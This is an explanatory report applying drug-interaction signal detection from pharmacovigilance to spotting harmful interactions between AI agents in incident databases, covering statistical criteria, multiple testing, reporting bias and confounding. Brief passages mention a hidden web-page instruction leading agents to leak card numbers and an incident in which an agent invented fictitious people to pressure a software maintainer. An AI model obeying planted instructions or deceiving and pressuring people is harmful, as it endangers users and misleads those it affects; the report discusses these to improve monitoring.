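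The chi-square criterion subtracts the expected count and 0.5 from the observed count, then divides by the square root of the expected count. A result above 2 is a signal, or above 2.6 in a stricter version. Two criteria use the proportional reporting ratio, which compares a harm's share of reports that list a drug with its share of reports that don't. The looser one requires the ratio's lower confidence limit for the pair to exceed the lower limit for each drug. The stricter one, the concomitant signal score, requires the pair's lower limit to exceed each drug's upper limit. The last two criteria use regression to test for a significant excess over the additive or the multiplicative baseline.

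In the first two columns of results below, neither drug has any effect alone, but together they multiply the risk by five. The last column gives the highest false-positive rate across the settings in which the separate risks simply add up.

| Criterion | Detected with about 1.5 reports | Detected with about 6 reports | Highest false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ω, lower limit above 0 | 9% | 58% | 5.5% |
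| Chi-square above 2 | 21% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Chi-square above 2.6 | 11% | 44% | 2.9% |
| Proportional reporting ratio | 19% | 57% | 12.7% |
| Concomitant signal score | 1% | 51% | 7.4% |
| Additive regression | Under 1% | 49% | 3.1% |
| Multiplicative regression | 4% | 76% | 6.5% |

With about 51 reports, every criterion detected every interaction.

The figures for 1.5 reports overstate sensitivity because Jung and Jung added one report to every joint count to avoid zeros. The simulation produced only half a report on average. Ω's 9% sensitivity is almost exactly the chance of getting two or more reports when half a report is expected, which suggests that Ω detected a signal only when the added report brought the total to at least three. Without that report, its sensitivity would have been nearer 1.4%.

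Chi-square seems better than Ω at detecting rare harms, but it gains that sensitivity by accepting very little evidence. Gosho and colleagues, who proposed it in *Utilization of chi-square statistics for screening adverse drug-drug interactions* (2017), found it more sensitive than Ω when a pair had two reports or fewer (9–29% against 3–24%), with slightly more false positives. A single report is enough to flag a pair whenever the expected count is below about 0.05. The misnamed flight scores 4.9, far above either threshold, and so would the 10,000 chance complaints among a million harmless combinations. A false-positive rate of 1% is tolerable when an analyst is checking one suspected pair, but not when screening every combination.

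Jung and Jung's figures for chi-square at low counts also need checking. They ran the same no-interaction setting twice, and the false-positive rate was 1.3% in one run and 11.2% in the other. Chance can't explain a gap that large over 3,000 repetitions.

The proportional reporting ratio did worst where both drugs raised the risk separately, because it never adds their effects together.

Ω had higher false-positive rates, up to 19%, when Jung and Jung defined "no interaction" to mean that the drugs' risks multiply. In the setting that produced the 19% rate, the risk was 0.01875% with neither drug, 0.03% and 0.05% with each drug alone, and 0.08% with both. The 0.08% risk matches the multiplicative baseline but is 31% above the additive one. Someone who cares about the number of people harmed would call this a real interaction that Ω detected 19% of the time. Some of those signals were still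 due to chance, as in the additive settings.

The multiplicative regression showed the opposite pattern. In a setting with about 81 reports and risks of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%, it detected the interaction in only 2.7% of runs, while all the other criteria detected it every time. The combined risk of 0.8% is what a multiplicative model predicts when there is no interaction (0.2% × 0.4% / 0.1%).

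Results on real data are much weaker. *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) used 9.2 million American reports to compare about 4,500 known interactions with a similar number of control combinations for which it found no published evidence of an interaction. It measured the chance that a randomly chosen known interaction scores higher than a randomly chosen control, which is 0.5 for guessing. This was 0.567 for Ω and 0.421 for additive regression. The best method for single drugs reached 0.71 on the same database. Ω's median score for the known interactions was below zero, so the usual threshold would have missed more than half of them.

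These methods may miss known drug interactions partly because doctors avoid combinations they know to be dangerous, which leaves few reports to count. Jung and Jung suggest this after finding only one of the known interactions they looked for in Korean data. The stomach drug domperidone and the heart drug amiodarone had just 18 joint reports, but four of them described the same heart-rhythm disturbance. If so, the methods may do better on interactions that nobody yet knows about, which are the ones that matter for AI, though this would be hard to prove.

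Jung and Jung recommend using several criteria together. This is a sensible way to spot fragile results, but agreement between the criteria is weak evidence. *Adverse Event Reporting Patterns Associated with Concomitant Use of 5-HT3 and NK-1*, which required a signal from five criteria at once, points out that all five use the same table of counts. If customers' reports are biased, all five will be wrong.

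### Millions of combinations

A thousand AI systems form 499,500 pairs. With 50 types of harm, that makes about 25 million combinations. If every combination had plenty of reports and none involved an interaction, the 2.5% chance of error at the lower limit would still produce about 620,000 false signals.

Most combinations will have no reports, which considerably reduces the number to check. Under the exact limits, a combination needs at least three reports to count as a signal. In a database of 30,000 reports that each name one pair and one harm, no more than 10,000 combinations can have that many. Reports that name more systems raise this maximum, because a report naming five systems contains ten pairs.

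Norén and colleagues had this problem when they screened the whole WHO database, which then held about three million reports. They first removed suspected duplicates, but their filter narrowly missed a series of 25 reports of squint that all named the same five medicines. The ten possible pairs of those medicines took up ten of the 20 highest places in the ranking.

The screen flagged 14,927 combinations. Some of the strongest reflected real problems that weren't drug interactions. The painkiller celecoxib and the antidepressant citalopram had 51 joint reports of "drug abuse", about 150 times the expected share, because pharmacists had confused the brand names Celebrex and Celexa and dispensed the wrong one. At the other end of the list, some combinations had just three reports, such as back pain after a tuberculosis vaccine and interferon. Norén and colleagues did not clinically assess the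 list, so the screen can't show how many of the 14,927 were interactions.

Statisticians have two standard corrections for testing many combinations at once. The stricter one, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable chance of any false signal by the number of tests. Dividing 5% by 25 million tests gives a threshold of two in a billion. For the duplicate orders, the chance of getting 40 or more reports when 14.3 are expected is about two in 100 million. That is about ten times the threshold, so the pair would fail the test.

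The analyst can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand which pairs have enough data to test. If 2,000 pairs each appear together in at least 50 reports, only 100,000 combinations need testing, the threshold rises to five in ten million, and the duplicate orders pass easily. The analyst must choose pairs by their total number of reports, not by how many describe the harm, because choosing by harm would bring back the chance results.

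The gentler correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of signals that are false. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst ranks the results by their probability of arising by chance, lowest first. A 5% limit keeps every result up to the last one whose probability is no more than 5% × its rank / the number of tests. *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (Bangard, Svendsen and colleagues, 2025) reports 682 signals of muscle disease before correction. A 10% limit kept 564 of them, but tightening it to 5% left only 107.

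### Looking again as reports arrive

A monitoring body will run its screen repeatedly, and each new look adds to the risk of a false alarm. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates that if researchers test accumulating data at the 5% level and there is no real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 25% after 20 and 32% after 50. Weekly checks for a year would therefore produce a false alarm for about one harmless combination in three, if each had enough reports for the test to work properly.

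This matters most for early warning. Norén and colleagues describe an existing system for single drugs that focuses on combinations that have only just crossed the threshold, which are the most likely to have crossed it by chance.

The remedy is to set a stricter threshold at each look. In alpha spending, the analyst decides in advance how much of the total 5% each look may use. According to *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, the US Food and Drug Administration often uses a related method, the maximised sequential probability ratio test. This test measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than a normal one, and signals if that measure ever crosses a boundary calculated for the whole monitoring period.

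*Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* explains that these methods normally require data from earlier looks to stay unchanged. AI incident data would break this assumption because database editors merge and correct old records, and companies may take weeks to establish which other system was involved. Saving a copy of the database at each look would let analysts tell whether a new signal comes from new reports or from edits to old ones.

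### Grouping similar systems and harms

Grouping similar systems and harms reduces the number of tests and gives each test more reports. Suppose the 1,000 systems run on 40 families of models, and the 50 harms fall into ten broad types. That leaves 820 pairs of families, including each family paired with itself, and 8,200 combinations of pair and harm type instead of 25 million. On average, each combination has about 3,000 times as many reports.

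However, a broad group can hide a specific problem. Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed (2023), in *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation*, tested this for harms by merging closely related medical terms, such as a dangerous heart rhythm and the abnormal heart tracings that often precede it. On matched test cases, Ω's score fell from 0.601 to 0.541. Even a grouping that makes medical sense can therefore mix a strong association with several weak ones.

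*Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* describes TreeScan, a method that lets analysts look for harms without choosing one level of detail in advance. It arranges harms in a tree, from specific diagnoses up to whole body systems, then tests every branch and corrects for the number of overlapping tests. For AI, one branch might run from "duplicate order" to "wrong order" to "financial loss". As with other methods, a shared cause can still look like a drug's effect.

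A newer approach models each system separately but also uses evidence from the others. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (Huang and Chakraborty, 2025) studies six statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs with similar but not identical side effects. For each drug and harm, its model estimates whether the strength of the association follows a pattern common to all statins or one specific to that drug. When a new statin has few reports, the model can draw on evidence from older statins where the drugs behave alike.

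In simulations with 1,491 harms, the model detected up to twice as many weak signals as existing methods when the drugs were moderately similar, and kept the false discovery rate below 5%. When the drugs were very similar, it detected at least 70% of harms that were 1.7 times as common as expected, while none of the other methods reached 70% even for harms three times as common as expected. The model offered little improvement when the drugs had almost nothing in common. The larger analysis took about 48 minutes, while the standard methods took under a minute.

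Shopping agents that share an underlying model resemble statins in this respect, so the idea is promising for AI. But Huang and Chakraborty tested single drugs, and nobody has measured the gain for pairs of AI systems, which would first require extending their model to pairs.

Knowledge about mechanisms can also help. In *Identifying Drug-Drug Interactions in Spontaneous Reports*, Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2024) raised the score of their statistical method from 0.620 to 0.722 by adding information on how each drug's biological targets relate to the harm. A rough equivalent for AI would be a record of which systems exchange data and what each can do.

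### Three or more systems

One online order may involve a shopping agent, a seller's agent and a payment agent. With 1,000 systems and 50 harms, there are about 8.3 billion combinations of three systems and a harm. Drug research has concentrated on pairs of drugs. *HODDI* (2025), a dataset of harms linked to larger sets of drugs, gives the shortage of data on these sets as one reason.

It is easy to mistake a harmful pair for a harmful trio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 orders in 10,000 go wrong with none of three agents, 20 with any one of them and 30 with most pairs, but 100 with the shopping agent and the seller's agent. If all three agents take part and 110 orders go wrong, that looks alarming beside the 40 one would expect from adding up the three separate effects. But the harmful pair is present in all those orders. The correct expectation, if the trio adds nothing new, is:

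sum of the three pair rates − sum of the three single rates + background rate

Here that is 160 − 60 + 10 = 110, so the payment agent is not part of the problem. The calculation needs seven rates besides the trio's own. For six systems it would need 63, and most of them would be based on very few reports.

Bangard and colleagues, in a July 2026 version of their paper, search for sets of any size, made up of drugs and drug families, without scoring every set. Their program starts with random sets and scores each by how unlikely its number of harm reports would be if those reports were spread at random. It then copies the high-scoring sets, swaps drugs between them, makes random changes and repeats. A separate random walk through sets that occur in the reports shows how unusual a score is. On 1.6 million American reports, including 536 of muscle disease, the search took under eight hours on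 a 24-core server and returned sets of one to six drugs.

The most striking combination was metformin, prasugrel, bisoprolol and simvastatin. Nine patients had taken all four drugs, and all nine had muscle disease. When the researchers fitted a regression, the other three drugs explained almost the whole signal and prasugrel added nothing significant. They stress that nobody has clinically confirmed this combination. Because the nine reports share the same four drugs and the same rare disease, some might also be duplicates of the same case.

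The follow-up regression is less suited to this purpose because it uses the multiplicative baseline. It confirmed a known interaction between colchicine and ciclosporin, but this kind of regression failed to find the one between cerivastatin and gemfibrozil. Anyone adapting the method to AI could keep the search and replace the final test with an additive one.

### What today's AI reports would allow

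Public AI incident databases are much too small for a screen of this sort. Nobody appears to have published a count of reports that name two separately deployed systems. Even if all 988 incidents in the MIT classification named two systems, and only 30 systems accounted for them all, each of the 435 possible pairs would average about two reports, spread over every type of harm. The real number is certainly far lower, and the AI Incident Database usually files repeated cases under one entry.

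With one or two reports, Ω can't give a signal under the exact limits, however strong the interaction. A full screen today would almost certainly find nothing, and that wouldn't be evidence of safety. Chi-square might flag some combinations, but most would rest on single complaints with tiny expected counts. For now, analysts can learn more by reading each multi-system case.

The duplicate-order example shows roughly how much data would be enough. If duplicate orders make up 8% of the pair's reports and the expected share is 2.9%, Ω first gives a signal at about seven duplicate orders among 88 joint reports, before any correction for multiple testing. If one order in 1,000 leads to a complaint (an assumed rate), 88 complaints would take about 88,000 orders between the same two agents. A large marketplace might process that many in a few days.

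## Reporting biases and shared causes that mislead the count

A large marketplace could collect enough complaints to rule out chance, but more complaints do not correct a bias in what people report. If customers are three times as likely to report a duplicate order when two particular agents handled it, extra data will only make the false signal look more certain. Only some of these distortions cancel out of the calculation.

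### Which distortions cancel

The additive comparison uses odds, here the number of reports of duplicate orders divided by the number of all other reports. If the shopping agent and the seller's agent do not interact, the odds for the pair should equal odds10 + odds01 − odds00, which the table calls E. Each row shows a case with no interaction in which something multiplies the number of certain reports by a factor k.

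| Reports that k multiplies | Observed odds for the pair | Expected odds for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the shopping agent | E | E |
| All duplicate orders | k × E | k × E |
| All that name both agents | E | E |
| Duplicate orders that name the shopping agent | k × E | k × odds10 + odds01 − odds00 |
| Duplicate orders that name both agents | k × E | E |

If customers of the shopping agent complain k times as often about everything, k multiplies both the duplicate orders and the other complaints, so it cancels within the odds. If customers everywhere report duplicate orders k times as often, k multiplies every term and the two sides still match. Norén and colleagues note that the additive estimate still holds under distortions that affect drugs and reactions separately. They found it harder to generalise about distortions tied to a particular drug and reaction, or to a particular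 pair of drugs.

The fourth row shows one such case, in which a news story makes customers of the shopping agent five times as likely to report duplicate orders (k = 5). The observed odds exceed the expected odds by (k − 1) × (odds01 − odds00), which creates a false excess whenever the seller's agent also causes duplicates. With the single-system rates used earlier (2% for the shopping agent, 1% for the seller's agent and 0.1% for neither), duplicates would make up 12.9% of the pair's reports against an expected 10.0%. If the story were about the seller's agent instead, the observed share would be the same but the expected share would be only 6.5%, so the pair would seem to have twice as many duplicates as it should. Publicity about the less harmful system creates a larger false excess because it also inflates the other system's larger contribution to the joint reports.

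A multiplicative baseline avoids this problem. *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems* (van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2002) works through eight ways in which under-reporting could affect two drugs and a reaction. When the interaction is measured with odds ratios, only a factor tied to both drugs and the reaction at once distorts it. In the paper's Dutch data, diuretics multiplied the odds of a report describing signs of heart failure by 1.29 in patients not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and by 3.04 in patients who were. Doctors may have been unusually ready or reluctant to report heart failure in patients on diuretics, but that would have affected both figures equally. Checking the multiplicative result is therefore sensible when a signal follows publicity about one system, even though that baseline misses many real interactions.

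Neither baseline can correct for the last row, in which customers report a particular harm more readily when both systems are present. Reports alone can't distinguish this from an interaction, but an analyst can calculate how much the reporting rate would have to rise to explain the excess. For the pair with 40 duplicate orders among 500 reports, it would have to rise by a factor of about 2.9. Van der Heijden and colleagues mention estimates that doctors sometimes report only one drug reaction in 70. A rise to three in 70 for one combination would be enough, and could plausibly happen.

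This kind of sensitivity analysis shows how fragile a signal is, but not whether the bias exists. For duplicate orders, a marketplace could check for the bias by comparing the number of double payments in its records with the number of complaints in each of the four groups. It couldn't do that for harms that leave no record, such as bad advice that a customer followed.

### Silence and publicity

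The master's thesis *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System* (Bai, 2025) cites estimates that the UK's reporting system receives fewer than 10% of serious drug reactions and only 2–4% of the others. AI incidents are probably no better covered. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages at which an incident can drop out before it reaches a public database: someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it, and the report has to be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If half of the incidents that reached each stage passed it (an invented rate), one in 64 would reach the database. Interaction harms might reach it even less often, because somebody also has to notice the second system.

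Uniform under-reporting, even when heavy, leaves fewer reports to count but does not create a false signal. However, reporting is often uneven because people judge harms against what they expected. Van der Heijden and colleagues give the example of hair loss, which doctors rarely report after chemotherapy because patients accept it as part of treatment. Doctors report it fairly often with terbinafine, an antifungal drug that many people take for unsightly toenails. Customers might similarly tolerate mistakes from a free experimental agent that they would report from an expensive one.

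The direction of reporting bias for an interaction may depend on how well known the interaction is. Van der Heijden and colleagues expect doctors to report a drug interaction more readily if it is already suspected, but to stop reporting it once it is common knowledge. Both expectations are reasonable but unmeasured. If reports about AI followed a similar pattern, complaints about two agents would rise when a newspaper described a fault in a similar pair, then fall when the companies listed it as a known issue, even though the number of failures stayed the same.

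Publicity about one product can also affect reports about related products. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* notes that the withdrawal of cerivastatin affected reports of muscle breakdown for other statins. It adds that recent studies have played down the effect of publicity on signals. Bai's summary of the research reaches a similar conclusion for the American database, but suggests that the effect may be large in the French one.

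AI incident databases are more affected by publicity because they rely heavily on the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* describes how the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a story about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. A database that collects news stories could therefore end up counting coverage that it prompted.

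The usual check is to compare reports from before and after the publicity. A signal that was already present is more credible, and one that appears only afterwards needs independent evidence. But a real harm can start shortly before the news breaks, and may be the reason for the story, so the dates alone can't show whether the harm is real.

The reporting system also affects the count. In *Cross-national disparities in drug interaction reporting and assessment between Switzerland and Austria*, Rainer, Martinez De la Torre and colleagues (2026) compared two countries with about nine million people each, similar age profiles and largely the same medicines. The analysis included 1,159 Swiss reports classified as drug interactions from 2008 to early 2024, and 340 Austrian ones. Swiss reports more often described mechanisms, such as a raised drug level, while Austrian reports more often described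 symptoms, such as delirium or dizziness. Specialists in clinical pharmacology assess reports in Switzerland, but Austria does not require their involvement. Patients and other consumers submitted 20% of the Austrian reports and 5% of the Swiss ones.

Rainer and colleagues suggest that specialist involvement may explain part of the gap, but a comparison of two countries can't establish that. The difference will cancel out if the Swiss file 3.4 times as many drug reports of every kind, but it may not if their specialists are better at recognising interactions. An organisation that pools AI reports from several countries or marketplaces should therefore calculate the expected count within each one before adding the results. This is called stratification, and its drawback is that each group has fewer reports.

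### Reports that are not independent

In the screen of the World Health Organization's database, the combination of cerivastatin and gemfibrozil with "neurological disorder" had the highest score in the published list of top results, with 659 reports and about 100 times the expected share. Heart block and depression also appeared near the top for the same two drugs. Norén and colleagues traced all three results to the 600 or so similar reports that a law firm sent in.

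Removing duplicates would not have solved this, because the reports described different patients. But one organisation had assembled them, perhaps by asking everyone the same questions, so they were much weaker evidence than 600 reports from 600 doctors. Shrinkage would not have helped either, because it guards against misleading scores from small counts, and these counts were large. The best check is to count sources as well as reports, and to recalculate the score with each major source removed. A signal that disappears when one source is removed is suspect, although that source may be the only one that looked for the harm.

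True duplicates are a bigger problem in news-based AI databases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about general trends. The monitor groups articles in four-day windows, so it can file a later article about the same event as a new incident. Matching names, dates and places will catch many of these copies, but it can also delete real cases. If the same pair of agents fails two customers in the same way on the same day, the customers' reports will be almost identical.

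The confusion between the brand names Celebrex and Celexa produced a different kind of error. When Norén and colleagues checked the original text, they found that the patients had not taken the two drugs together, and that somebody had coded the pharmacists' mistake as "drug abuse". They were still glad to have found the confusion, since it was dangerous and worth fixing.

A complaint may also mention two agents because their names are similar and the customer installed the wrong one, or because the customer had just switched between them. A transaction reference shared by both systems would show that they interacted, but without one, someone has to read the complaint to find out.

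### One harm that hides another

A large number of reports about one problem can hide a signal for another, an effect called masking. Suppose the two agents still have 40 reports of duplicate orders, but 1,000 of their customers also complain about a data leak. Duplicate orders now make up 2.7% of the pair's 1,500 reports, slightly below the expected 2.9%, so the signal disappears even though just as many customers paid twice.

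Bai studied a similar case during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ritonavir, an antiviral long used against HIV, slows the breakdown of the cholesterol drug atorvastatin, which can lead to muscle damage. In late 2021, American regulators authorised Paxlovid, a COVID-19 treatment that contains ritonavir, and many older people began to take it. The table covers reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's database that name atorvastatin and one of the antivirals. The expected counts come from the additive formula and Bai's figures.

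| Period | Reports naming both | Muscle damage | Expected | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 to 2019 | 614 | 180 (29%) | 114 | 0.66 |
| 2020 to September 2023, without Paxlovid | 516 | 320 (62%) | 113 | 1.50 |
| 2020 to September 2023, with Paxlovid | 2,020 | 365 (18%) | 296 | 0.29 |

Paxlovid added about 1,500 joint reports, but only 45 of them described muscle damage, and Ω fell from 1.50 to 0.29. Bai attributes this mainly to masking by unrelated complaints. Part of the fall could reflect a lower risk, however, because people take Paxlovid for five days, while people with HIV may take ritonavir for years. The counts can't separate these two explanations.

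The earlier rise from 0.66 to 1.50 is also hard to explain. Bai suggests that the pandemic brought in enough reports to reveal the interaction, or that hurried doctors were less careful about prescribing the drugs together. The rise could also come from a batch of related reports about heavily medicated patients, although Bai did remove duplicates. Up to 2022, the reports of muscle damage that named both drugs listed about 31 medicines each on average, compared with 13 for those that named only one. Of the reports that named both, 82% came from the United States, compared with 53% and 39% for the two groups that named only one.

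Changing the comparison group can reduce masking. When Bai compared atorvastatin only with other statins, Ω for the pandemic period was almost the same with Paxlovid (0.49) as without it (0.48). But the same comparison gave −0.04 for the years before the pandemic and would have missed a well-established interaction. Other statins also damage muscles, so atorvastatin stands out less among them.

*Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* applied this check to one drug, methylphenidate. The drug accounted for 51% of the reports on its class of medicines, enough to mask its own signals and those of other drugs. It still showed no strong signal when compared against about 430,000 reports on all types of children's medicines, so masking probably didn't explain its good result. For AI, an analyst could exclude the data-leak complaints and count again. The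 analyst needs to set the exclusion rules beforehand, because someone who can freely choose which complaints to drop can create almost any signal.

### A system left off the report

Customers who don't know that a seller uses an AI agent will not name it. If they leave it out at random, the signal weakens only modestly. Suppose half of the 500 reports on the two agents name only the shopping agent. The 250 reports that still name both agents then include 20 duplicate orders, against an expected count of about eight, which is still a clear signal.

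Selective omission is more dangerous because it can make agents appear to interact when they do not, even if every customer describes their own case truthfully. Suppose that the agents do not interact, so only about 14 of their 500 reports describe duplicate orders. Customers who are charged twice check the receipt and name the seller's agent, but only a quarter of customers with other complaints do. About 136 reports then name both agents, and the 14 duplicates make up more than 10% of them. If everyone else's reports are complete, the expected number of duplicates among those 136 is about four.

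Drug reports label each medicine as suspected or merely taken, so analysts can test how much a result depends on those labels. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of central nervous system adverse events associated with sevoflurane* first counted only reports that listed the anaesthetic as the main suspect. When it added reports that listed the drug as a secondary suspect, 71.6% of the signals agreed between the two analyses, so more than a quarter depended on how reporters had labelled the drug.

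The same comparison would work for AI reports with role labels, but it can't recover a system that nobody listed. Automatic logging could, if the software attached the identity of every system to every complaint. Adding the missing names only to complaints that look like interactions would recreate the bias.

### Causes that two systems share

Two systems can also fail together because of a shared outside cause. Epidemiologists call this confounding, and it would mislead an analyst even if everyone reported every harm. No published study appears to have measured it for pairs of AI systems in incident data, so the examples here are hypothetical.

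Suppose two marketplaces host the same shopping agent and seller's agent. Customers often use the two agents together in Marketplace A but rarely do in Marketplace B. Marketplace A also has a faulty checkout page that sometimes charges customers twice, whichever agents they use. The table shows the reports of duplicate orders.

| Agents named | Marketplace A | Marketplace B | Both marketplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
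| Neither | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 990 of 99,000 (1%) | 1,090 of 100,000 (1.1%) |
| Shopping agent only | 50 of 500 (10%) | 45 of 4,500 (1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |
| Seller's agent only | 50 of 500 (10%) | 45 of 4,500 (1%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |
| Both | 40 of 400 (10%) | 1 of 100 (1%) | 41 of 500 (8.2%) |

In the combined data, customers reported 41 duplicate orders for the pair against an expected 13.5, which looks like a strong interaction. Within each marketplace, however, the agents make no difference. Stratifying by marketplace raises the expected count to 40 + 1 = 41, which matches the reports. This works only if the reports record the marketplace and the analyst thinks to use it. It would still miss a faulty payment service that both marketplaces use for some orders.

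Difficult tasks can have the same effect. A customer planning a trip through six countries may use both a booking agent and a visa assistant, while someone booking a weekend away needs neither. Complicated trips go wrong more often, with or without software. Drug researchers call this problem confounding by indication, where the illness that leads a doctor to prescribe a medicine also causes the harm attributed to it. An analyst could compare trips with the same number of stops, but two trips with six stops may still differ in ways nobody recorded.

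An attack might involve two systems that never exchange a message. For example, a criminal could hide instructions on a web page that both a shopping agent and an expenses assistant read, and each might then leak the same customer's card number. Reports would name both products. If one criminal group targeted people who used both, there would be more leaks involving the pair than each product's separate leak rate would predict.

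A shared base model is a harder case because it can produce both false and real signals of interaction. If the model's developer releases a faulty update, every product built on it may fail in the same week, and reports from that week can make two of those products look as though they interact. Comparing reports week by week would reveal this. But suppose the shopping agent misreads an unusual product code, and the seller's agent, which should query odd orders, runs on the same model and makes the same mistake. A seller's agent built on another model might have caught it. The signal is then real, because this pairing leaves customers worse off, even though neither agent influenced how the other read the code. An investigator should look for the same problem in pairs of other products that share the model.

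Negative controls can reveal the presence of some hidden causes without identifying them. One kind is a harm that the suspected interaction could not produce. If the shopping agent and the seller's agent also seem to cause more forgotten passwords, something about their customers or how they complain is probably affecting the count. Another kind is a pair of systems that share the platform, model or web page but can't exchange information. An excess of duplicate orders in that pair would point to the shared cause.

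A negative control that shows no sign of bias is only partly reassuring, because a control can reveal only distortions that also affect it. For example, a newspaper story about duplicate orders may prompt more people to report them, but it would not make anyone report a forgotten password, so a count of password reports would miss the bias. Choosing a suitable control therefore requires a good guess about what is distorting reports of the suspected harm.

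### How often the systems met

Without data on how often two systems interact, an analyst can't calculate how often their interactions cause harm. A rise in reports might mean that the pair has become more dangerous, or only that more people are using it. A lack of reports might mean that the systems interact safely, or that they rarely interact.

Mengesha and colleagues show that incident counts can rise while the risk per conversation falls. The AI Incident Database had two entries on chatbots and self-harm in the United States for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using published figures on users and responses, they estimated that conversations in which users sought support related to self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, and that harmful ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about 33%, even though more people were harmed.

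Those estimates rest on strong assumptions, notably that OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT apply to every other chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues roughly accounted for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify. They recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. That is good advice for AI interactions, where even the order of magnitude will often be unknown.

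Data on self-driving cars are much better. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compared these records with the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the monthly counts from the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported at least one collision in every month.

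The paper also divided the number of incidents in the database by the miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was roughly flat while the rate per million miles declined, which the paper interprets as a sign that driving increased but danger did not. The evidence for a decline is weak, because a trend of that size would appear about 27% of the time even if the true rate were steady. The count may also include incidents that happened outside California or involved Teslas under human supervision, which don't belong in a rate based on California's autonomous miles.

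To study an interaction between two companies' cars, an analyst would need to know how often the cars met as well as the total distance they drove. If both companies doubled their driving on the same streets, their cars would meet roughly four times as often, so reports of trouble between them could quadruple even if the risk per meeting stayed the same.

For shopping agents, a marketplace's transaction records could provide the exposure, meaning how often the agents interacted. The records would not correct uneven reporting of the harm, nor would they remove confounding from causes such as the faulty checkout page in Marketplace A. On the open internet, nobody has a complete list of interactions to count.

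### Blame and silence

Doctors who report a drug reaction usually have little to gain from blaming one manufacturer over another, but a company whose agent was involved in a failed order may have a refund, a lawsuit or a contract at stake. Nobody has measured how such motives affect AI incident reports, but the algebra shows which kinds of blame would distort the count most.

If the shopping agent's operator wants to avoid paying for duplicate orders, it has a reason to name the seller's agent in complaints about those orders and not in others. Doing so creates the same false interaction as the customers who examine their receipts. The exaggeration would largely cancel if the operator named the seller's agent in a fixed share of its complaints, whatever they were about.

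Silence, by contrast, lowers the count. Two companies that know their agents clash might refund customers quickly and ask them not to discuss it. Reports about that combination would then fall while other complaints about the same agents continued, and the pair could look safer than it is without either company lying.

A competitor could also invent complaints. Norén and colleagues list fraudulent reports among the known weaknesses of drug databases, and AI makes them easier to produce. In the AI Security Institute's incident, an agent created several fictitious people to put pressure on one software maintainer. An agent could just as easily write 600 complaints in different styles, which a search for near-identical text would miss. Requiring a valid transaction reference would stop most fake complaints, unless the competitor was willing to place real orders.

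To check for selective blame or silence, an analyst could calculate the signal separately for customers' complaints and for each operator's reports. If only the shopping agent's operator reports an excess, the analyst should not blame its rival yet. A marketplace could also inspect a random sample of orders, whether or not anyone had complained. Rare harms require large samples, since a failure that affects three orders in 1,000 would appear only about 30 times in a sample of 10,000. Inspection also works only if the inspector can recognise the harm. In the German petrol markets, an inspector who examined any single sale would have found nothing wrong.

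## Choosing which signals people should review

Norén and colleagues' screen of the World Health Organization's database flagged 14,927 combinations, far more than anyone could investigate. Most of the choices about which combinations people review therefore have to be automated.

*A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance* (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020) describes the best test of this step so far. In September 2016, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre tried to find new drug interactions as part of its normal work. Many regulators and drug companies routinely screen reports for the effects of single drugs, but Hult and colleagues knew of no other organisation that routinely screened for interactions.

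### The ranking model

The centre ranked combinations with a model from *The Development and Evaluation of Triage Algorithms for Early Discovery* (Strandell, Caster and colleagues, 2013). The researchers matched each of 324 known interactions with 20 combinations not known to interact, then used logistic regression to find which features of the reports best separated the two groups. The resulting models were better than Ω alone at both recognising established interactions and picking out the combinations that experts judged to be signals.

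The table gives some of the weights in the version Hult and colleagues used.

| Evidence | Weight | How often it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The lower limit of Ω is above zero | 0.6 | Once |
| The drugs could interact through an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 0.4 | Once |
| The reporter marked both drugs as "interacting" | 0.6 | For every report |
| The written account contains a word starting with "interact" | 0.4 | For every report |
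| The patient took only these two drugs, at overlapping times, and the harm eased after stopping one or both | 0.4 | For every report |
| A drug's effect was stronger or weaker than usual, and the harm returned after restarting one or both | 0.2 | For every report |

The enzyme row covers cases like terfenadine and ketoconazole.

The model adds up the weights and converts the total into a score between 0.04 and 1. A weight of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If 0.04 is the score of a combination with none of this evidence, a high Ω alone raises it only to about 0.07. Adding a plausible enzyme, three reports marked "interacting" and two accounts that mention an interaction raises it to about 0.60. The score is useful only for deciding what to read first. A score of 0.60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of a real interaction, because one in 21 of the combinations used to fit the model was a known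 interaction, and the share in a whole database is surely much lower.

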